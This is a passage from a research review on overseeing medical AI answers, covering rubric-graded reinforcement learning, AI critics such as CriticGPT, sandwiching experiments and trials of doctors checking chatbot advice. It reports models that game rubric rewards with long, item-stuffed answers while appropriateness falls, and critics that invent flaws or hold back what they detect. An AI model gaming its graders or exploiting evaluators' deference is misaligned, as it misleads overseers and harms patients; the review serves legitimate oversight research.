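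Graders are less reliable when they have to find errors without specific criteria. A clinician reviewed 60 items from an early version of MeditronFO's training data, and two AI judges then looked for the same problems. The judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to put specific facts in the rubric.

#### Shared blind spots

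Adding a second AI grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained medical and scientific models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They counted a grader as wrong when it judged a criterion met but three leading models all judged it unmet. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions.

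In 36% of the errors, the answer met only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires both the small benefit of antibiotics and the risk of resistance, for example, a grader might pass an answer that mentions only the benefit. GPT-5 was lenient in a similar way when it graded updated guidelines in ChronoEvo. In another 35% of the errors, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The three leading models may also miss some errors, and this method can't detect an error that any of them shares with the grader.

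Graders may also favour their own output or that of related models. To reduce this risk in another test, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues chose two of their three AI judges from outside the family of the model that wrote their training answers. ClinAlign's policy and grader both belong to the Qwen3 family. A yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for this bias than an overall preference does, but the bias can remain where the wording is vague.

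### When the policy learns to satisfy the rubric

In the example rubric, adding the advice about fever to answer A raises its score from 0.57 to 0.78. The answer would earn the same reward if it instead both mentioned constipation and told the child to drink enough, although the fever advice matters most if the child becomes seriously ill.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for what they call appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is measured with a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians'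 criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The incentive to name more items was visible before training. Naming one more relevant item in an answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The researchers then grouped related criteria, added conditions under which a whole group fails, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Appropriateness rose to 36.8 and the score on detailed criteria to 35.0. Having the grader give one overall score based on the whole original list worked equally well. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone was not the problem. The best of these rewards recovered only about 11 of the 28 points lost.

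Mahmoud and colleagues point to another cause, which may account for some of the rest. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric writer can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. After the model was trained with the stronger grader, AI judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

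Both studies used small models. They also relied on AI judges to detect the decline, and doctors might rate the answers differently. Both took their medical rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, so some of the harm may come from those rubrics. Still, the two teams found the same pattern with different models and different AI judges. A laboratory could guard against the decline by having doctors who haven't seen the rubric compare answers from before and after training. That would take a few hundred comparisons, far fewer than training on preferences requires.

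### Tests that resemble the training

Most of the reported improvements were measured on HealthBench, which also scores answers by adding up criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and tests on the remaining 1,000. Gunjal and colleagues split the benchmark similarly to compare rubrics. Testing on new questions shows that the model has not simply memorised answers, but it may still have learned what HealthBench's criteria tend to reward, which is not the same as giving better medical advice. ProMedical has a similar weakness because the same process produced its training and test rubrics, although physicians checked every answer in the test.

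ClinAlign provides better evidence, since its training questions came from other sources and the trained models also improved on general writing tasks. But it doesn't report appropriateness separately, so its results can't rule out the decline described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. ClinAlign's training usually stopped within 20 steps, compared with 300 in that study, which may have limited any harm. In that study's repeat of the training, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

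A test without a rubric is a useful check on rubric scores. The model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gained nearly six points on HealthBench, but its accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%.

Longer answers can also inflate HealthBench scores. OpenAI's correction for this subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied it to their own models, which had learned from example answers, not rubrics, and wrote longer replies than before. About half of the models' improvement on HealthBench remained. The reply about the baby's fever would lose 26 points under the same correction.

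### What rules save and what they leave to experts

Doctors can review a written rule once instead of reviewing every answer it covers. At the earlier price of $75 a pair, three doctors' votes on ClinAlign's 16,872 additional questions would have cost about $1.27 million. The principles covered those questions with no further votes, although doctors had to work on the first 7,034 questions to develop the principles.

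Rules are also easier to update than labels. When Cochrane published its 2019 review, a laboratory with a rubric for the parent's question could have replaced "says that the evidence is insufficient" with "says that the benefit may be small and weighs it against resistance." The grader would then have applied the new criterion to every answer, and no old votes for B would have offset it in the reward. The policy would still have needed more training before its answers changed.

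This works only if the outdated fact is written in the rule. The published examples of ClinAlign's principles mostly concern conduct, such as admitting uncertainty or giving next steps in a clear order, and remain sound when a trial overturns a treatment. GPT-5.1 supplies many of the medical details when it turns a principle into criteria, so an outdated fact could enter thousands of rubrics without appearing in any of the 119 principles. Giving the model current guidelines while it writes the criteria should help, but Geng and colleagues had mixed results with a version of ProMedical that drew on medical references. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.3% on their most detailed measure and fell from 81.9% to 81.6% on the simplest. RubricsTree bases each check on medical literature or expert judgement, which makes it easier to find the checks that a new guideline affects.

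A wrong principle also does more damage than a wrong vote, because it can affect every question that matches it rather than one pair of answers. But a panel can examine 119 principles far more carefully than thousands of votes, and it can ask specialists to review the principles in their field.

Experts must still know what belongs in the rubric. If no one thinks to include constipation, the grader won't reward answers that mention it, however accurately it applies the other criteria. Disputed questions are even harder, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to apply where guidelines are ambiguous. But doctors who disagree about antibiotics could still add a criterion that a good answer explains the dispute, even if neither A nor B does.

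## AI critics and assistants for human evaluators

An AI assistant might help experts notice what they would otherwise overlook. Before a doctor chooses between two replies about preventive antibiotics, the assistant could point out that neither mentions constipation, or look up the latest review of the trials. The doctor still chooses, and that choice becomes the preference label.

### Recursive reward modelling

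*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced the general form of this idea, called recursive reward modelling. A user first trains an assistant on tasks that the user can judge unaided. The assistant then helps the user judge a more capable model, which helps the user judge the next one.

One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to produce one label is slow and expensive, so assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each job is narrower than writing a novel, and most educated people could do it. For the parent's question, one assistant could find the trials, another summarise them, and a third list possible causes that the reply leaves out.

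The scheme assumes that judging an output is easier than producing one, which Leike and colleagues support with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time, but checking a proposed route is quick. They concede that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds if the model has to explain its answer. An explanation gives a doctor something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

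They also see a danger in dividing the work among assistants. If no assistant examines some aspect of the answer, training may push that aspect in any direction. It was an open question whether errors accumulate from one model to the next. In medicine, an assistant with outdated knowledge might flag current advice as a mistake. A doctor who trusted it would rate the advice lower, and the next model would learn from that rating and then help evaluate its successor.

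### Sandwiching

If people can't judge a model's answers unaided, it is hard to tell whether assistance has worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Cotra proposed a way to test this. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without expert help. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the two groups' abilities.

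Cotra's main example of the underlying problem was health advice. GPT-3 had learned enough about symptoms and remedies that it could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user. The specific sandwiching projects in the post, however, were about coding, translation, and questions in fields such as economics and physics.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the health example into a challenge in which a group of non-clinicians must get a model to give only appropriate medical advice, without involving a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The model has memorised more medical research than any clinician, but some of it is inaccurate, dated or debunked. The group might begin by asking the same question in many ways and accepting only answers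 that stay the same. This would catch some guesses but little outdated guidance, because a model may repeat outdated guidance as consistently as current guidance.

In a full sandwiching experiment, experts check the result only at the end. If the non-experts have failed, researchers revise the method and try again, until it works on the first attempt without expert feedback. Because success means matching the experts, the experiment can't detect mistakes that the experts share. It also needs experts who are better than the model, and they are now harder to find in medicine, since GPT-5.4 outscored specialists on HealthBench Professional. A panel working slowly from current evidence may have to replace the individual expert.

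*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that are beyond any single expert. It uses complementary labels, which say that an option is wrong without saying which one is right. A cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing the true diagnosis. In the simplest case, a question has K options and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will pick that option one time in K − 1, so its accuracy is

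1 − (K − 1)q

where q is how often it picks an option that an expert has ruled out. With four options and q = 10%, the model is right 70% of the time. Real specialists would rule out options in their own field, not random ones, so this simple formula could be off.

### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version of sandwiching in which people could only chat with a model. The model had 52 billion parameters and had been trained with RLHF to be helpful. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection that ranges from school to professional level. Another group had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Each group began with five people, who answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. They could not search the web.

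| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either they or the model did alone. They reported that it helped to ask for individual facts before asking the whole question, or to clear the conversation and test each option separately as true or false. With the story, they could ask the model for a quotation and then search the text for it.

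The researchers removed one person from each group for doing too well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the story questions). This kept the participants' unaided accuracy below the model's, as sandwiching requires, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible in real oversight. This feedback seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

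More worryingly, the model's help raised participants' confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims that they could not check.

### Critics that point out flaws

A critique lists possible flaws in an answer, whereas a chat leaves the evaluator to think of the right questions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques by imitating human examples. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of long texts. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, some with a deliberately planted flaw that was hard to spot. For each kind of summary, one evaluator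 worked alone and another could see eight critiques from the model.

Evaluators who were given critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help, so they still missed more than half. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the evaluators had not simply accepted more bad criticisms.

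Most of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out, which is encouraging because omissions are hard to notice in medical answers. But the model had the full text to compare with the summary. No single document lists everything that a reply about urinary infections should mention, so a medical critic would have to rely on its own knowledge or on a search.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models were better at detecting flawed answers than at describing the flaws, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. A critic may therefore have information about a flaw that it fails to give the evaluator.

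#### CriticGPT

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The team used RLHF for the critic too, so people had to judge critiques. To make this easier, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should find.

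Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones for 63% of programs with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Those reviewers were contractors from OpenAI's pool with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so more often than people. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

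reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. No one knew which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of RLHF.

Critiques that contractors edited from CriticGPT's drafts were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than those CriticGPT wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly contributed by removing invented problems.

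McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a flaw the critic invented.

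Inserting errors would also suit medicine. A doctor could put a wrong dose into a good reply and record the correction, and successive editions of a guideline would be an easy source of outdated recommendations. Training on missing advice may be harder, because CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the answer, and a reply that fails to mention constipation contains no obvious passage to quote.

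#### Errors that evaluators share

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They warned that this assumption could fail if the critic introduced new consistent biases, because every evaluator would see the same mistakes. If the critic invents a flaw and most of the doctors who read the critique believe it, a majority vote can't correct the error.

A small test in scientific peer review suggests that a shared critique might strongly influence evaluators. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI critique of it and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average changed little, but nearly all the disagreement disappeared. This could be chance, since the test covered only one paper and the two sets of ratings came from different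 people. But if the critique did anchor the ratings, the higher agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers in a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Across 5,834 responses, participants generally preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Because the survey measured opinion, persuasive reviews would do well on it whether or not they were accurate.

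One precaution is to make evaluators commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-assessment tool that shows the AI's evaluation only after reviewers have finished their own, then sets out the differences side by side. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that teams do worse when people see the AI's answer before attempting the problem. For preference labels, this order would also preserve the doctor's unassisted choice, which a laboratory needs to measure the critic's effect.

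### Evaluators who know that the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies that put people closer to the position of someone who evaluates a strong model today. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In both studies it was right on exactly 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted every answer would score 75%.

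The first study recruited 192 people online. Each answered one two-choice question on each of four subjects: medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They could not search the web. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. The two-sided arguments made no significant difference overall, although people who saw them did better when the model was wrong. A promised £6 bonus for effective questioning had no detectable effect.

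The second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to research when checking its answer.

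People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At 20 minutes per question, the participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

Among the first 67 participants, those with the list of questions did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). For the other 39, the researchers changed the instructions and added $15 for every correct answer, and the disadvantage disappeared. The list was part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a non-expert. It made people less inclined to accept GPT-4's correct answers, but not its incorrect ones.

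Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the group paid for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs. A participant might verify one correct statement in GPT-4's reasoning and take it as support for the conclusion. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it, would have a similar effect.

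Another explanation is that the questions were misleading, so honest research often led to the wrong answer. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. If reading the answers had seriously biased the main group, these ten would probably have done better. But their scores varied widely, and with so few people the average is uncertain by about four points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

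These studies used older models, two-choice questions and mostly non-experts, so they can't show that AI assistance fails in general. Experiments with practising doctors give better evidence on whether medical training protects against such errors.

### The test that assistance has to pass

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the data from Bowman and colleagues' exam questions. People who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who answered wrongly. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. This is the opposite of what we might expect if skilful questioning exposed the model's mistakes. People may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer otherwise. The message counts don't prove this, because difficult questions would produce both longer conversations and more errors.

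The scores fit this explanation well. People alone got 57.2% of the four-choice exam questions right. If they knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

Suppose they answered those questions themselves and accepted the model's answer to the others, with the model right 57.2% of the time on both kinds of question. Their combined accuracy would be

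0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

or 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that they achieved. The close match is partly luck, since questions that are hard for people are probably hard for models too. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and accuracy. People may have gained something from checking quotations against the text, or they may have prompted the model better.

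Under these assumptions, the advantage over a model with accuracy m is k(1 − m). This is 18 points for a model that is right 57.2% of the time, but only 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time. Even the 4-point estimate is optimistic, because a better model is likely to have learned what people already know, so they will recognise a smaller share of its remaining mistakes.

A method of oversight should therefore outperform both an unaided person and plain deference, in which the evaluator accepts whatever the model prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using any such method had outperformed deference to a modern frontier model. Deference is also useless as a source of labels, because labels that repeat the model's judgement can't correct it, and an AI grader could supply them more cheaply.

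To see what beating deference requires, let c be the share of the model's wrong answers that the evaluator corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the evaluator wrongly overturns. On a two-choice question, the evaluator's accuracy is

m + (1 − m)c − mf

This is higher than m only if

c / f > m / (1 − m)

When a model is right 75% of the time, evaluators improve on its accuracy only if they correct its errors at more than three times the rate at which they overturn its right answers. The ratio must exceed nine for a model that is right 90% of the time, and nineteen for one that is right 95% of the time.

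Recchia and colleagues' first study fell short of this. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had originally answered wrongly, and 72 answered it correctly, so c was 37.5%. Overall accuracy of 71% implies that f was about 18%, a ratio of about two. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. A model that is consistently wrong would offer fewer such clues.

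Recchia and colleagues cite a wider review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to do better than the person alone when the person was stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Judging by the HealthBench Professional scores, doctors may now often be the weaker partner.

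A laboratory could run this test before using a medical critic to collect labels. Doctors would choose between two answers, read the critique and choose again, and a panel with the current evidence would decide which choices were right. If the model's own preference were right 90% of the time, 500 pairs would contain only about 50 errors, too few to measure c precisely. The laboratory could create more errors by planting outdated doses and withdrawn recommendations. However, McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs differed from natural ones and were harder for people to catch, so the laboratory would still need to collect some of the model's own mistakes.

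## Trials of doctors checking AI answers

Several trials have tested whether medical training protects doctors from persuasive wrong answers. They measured clinical decisions, such as the diagnosis a doctor made after reading a chatbot's advice. None collected preference labels or used the results to train a model.

Doctors in these trials usually spent about ten minutes on a case and wrote a diagnosis in their own words, whereas an evaluator labelling training data picks one of two finished answers, often much faster. In several trials, the researchers also planted errors more often than a good model would make them. The effects on labels could therefore be larger or smaller than the effects on diagnoses.

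The central judgement is still the same. A doctor sees a model's advice on a case and must decide whether to accept it. The trials measure how often doctors correct wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, and these two rates determine whether checking improves on the model's own answers. Some trials also show whether explanations or warnings change those rates.

### Doctors with access to a chatbot

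In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

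The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so access to GPT-4 may have helped a little or done slight harm. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than doctors without it (interval 2 to 30). That estimate is rough because it comes from three runs of the model with a prompt the researchers had refined in advance.

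The trial took place in late 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. More than half of the doctors had never used a chatbot or had used one less than once a month. Later trials, with newer models or more structured ways of using them, found larger benefits.

One of these trials tested treatment decisions. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

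Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences found the largest benefit, in a trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources (an adjusted difference of 27.5 points). Every participant had first taken a course on using AI, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the training.

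Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that assessed a case, compared its view with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's view scored 75% at first and 82% after revising. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85%, and the 75% was the comparison score for both groups. Some of the first group's improvement may simply reflect a second look at the case.

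In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases with 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists. Participants could name up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one 57.5% of the time with GPT-5's suggestions and 37.2% of the time without them.

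The table gives medians for the first trial and averages for the others. Scores cannot be compared across rows because the cases and scoring differed.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

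In every row, the model alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, although the gap in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. So none of these trials shows doctors doing better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers, the baseline that Recchia and colleagues wanted any method of oversight to beat.

#### Right advice that doctors reject

In the kidney trial, participants answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise. In 178 instances, the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers (47.8%) and left the other 93 wrong.

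Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 seem to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so the risk when the advice is wrong is probably higher than 1 in 69. Still, these doctors lost far more by distrusting good advice than by trusting bad advice. An evaluator who behaved like them would often keep a wrong label after reading a correct critique.

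An essay in JAMA, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that when AI is consistently better than people, AI alone also beats people and AI together. The Lahore trial gives some reason to keep doctors involved. According to LUMS, the university that ran it, doctors outscored the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi said the AI seemed to have missed warning signs and context in those cases. Some of the doctors' wins must be luck, since the weaker participant will win some cases whenever scores are noisy. Doctors would add most if someone could identify in advance the cases where they are likely to be right and the model wrong.

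#### Who answers first

Everett and colleagues' results suggest that doctors score lower when they are asked to answer before seeing the AI's view. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (interval 1.1 to 16). The AI was more accurate than the doctors, so any arrangement that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. The higher scores are therefore a poor reason to show the AI's view first when the aim is to collect labels that can correct the model.

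The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In the arm where doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but its analysis leaned towards the doctor's answer. A laboratory that wants an independent critique should therefore hide the doctor's answer from the critic.

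### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi's group then tested what happens when an AI gives doctors bad advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

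The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Only half of the recommendations in the second group contained errors. If those errors did not affect the other three cases, the average loss on a faulty case was about 28 points. However, every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the loss may have come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled.

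#### Wrong suggestions in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect among 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories that help decide what care a patient needs next. With each mammogram, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

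The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The last column is the average of the two accuracy rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
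| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The very experienced group did about as well, and the other two groups did worse. When the suggestion was wrong, experience more than doubled how often radiologists chose the right category, but even the very experienced group did so less than half the time. That group had only five people, so its exact accuracy is uncertain.

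AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later eye-tracking study that gives a clue to how this happens. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

A critic could affect labelling in a similar way. If it lists two minor flaws in a reply about a child's urinary infections but not the omission of constipation as a possible cause, the doctor may search less carefully for missing causes than they would alone.

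#### Mistakes that doctors would make anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same error without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some, so diagnoses made with and without them could be compared. The doctors could give up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without.

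When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. By these estimates, about two thirds of the agreement would have occurred without the AI's influence. The difference of 17 percentage points suggests automation bias but was not statistically significant.

The 38.8% matters for labelling even if automation bias turns out to be small, because it means that doctors and the AI often made the same mistake independently. Hiding the AI's view from evaluators would not remove these errors from their labels.

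#### How strong the evidence is

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that the evidence for harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The review found stronger evidence of benefit in narrow detection tasks. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers detected at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

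The Swedish result is compatible with automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their suggestions wrong, and a system that is right more often can improve overall results even if readers accept most of its mistakes. Sánchez is too pessimistic about open-ended diagnosis, because the review treats Goh and colleagues' trial as the only randomised one on that question and leaves out the later trials with larger benefits.

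### Explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help doctors use AI advice. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

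Showing doctors the model's step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 points compared with working alone (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points compared with seeing only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The figures on wrong advice don't support that conclusion well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. With a bare diagnosis, the rate was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. So the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The step-by-step format still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, perhaps because the reasoning led radiologists to accept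 more of the correct diagnoses.

When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the ranked list, choosing its incorrect top diagnosis 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. The right diagnosis was lower on the list in about three of the 20 cases, so some radiologists passed over it. With so few cases, the exact rates are unreliable. But a laboratory should be cautious about showing evaluators a model's ranked answers, since doctors may copy the order.

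### Warnings from other models

Dratsch suggested in the press release that showing an AI system's confidence might reduce automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea and is the closest medical test so far of doctors using other AIs to check one AI's advice.

Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. For each case, this group saw a warning made up of a numerical rating and a coloured light, both based on three models' average confidence in the recommendation.

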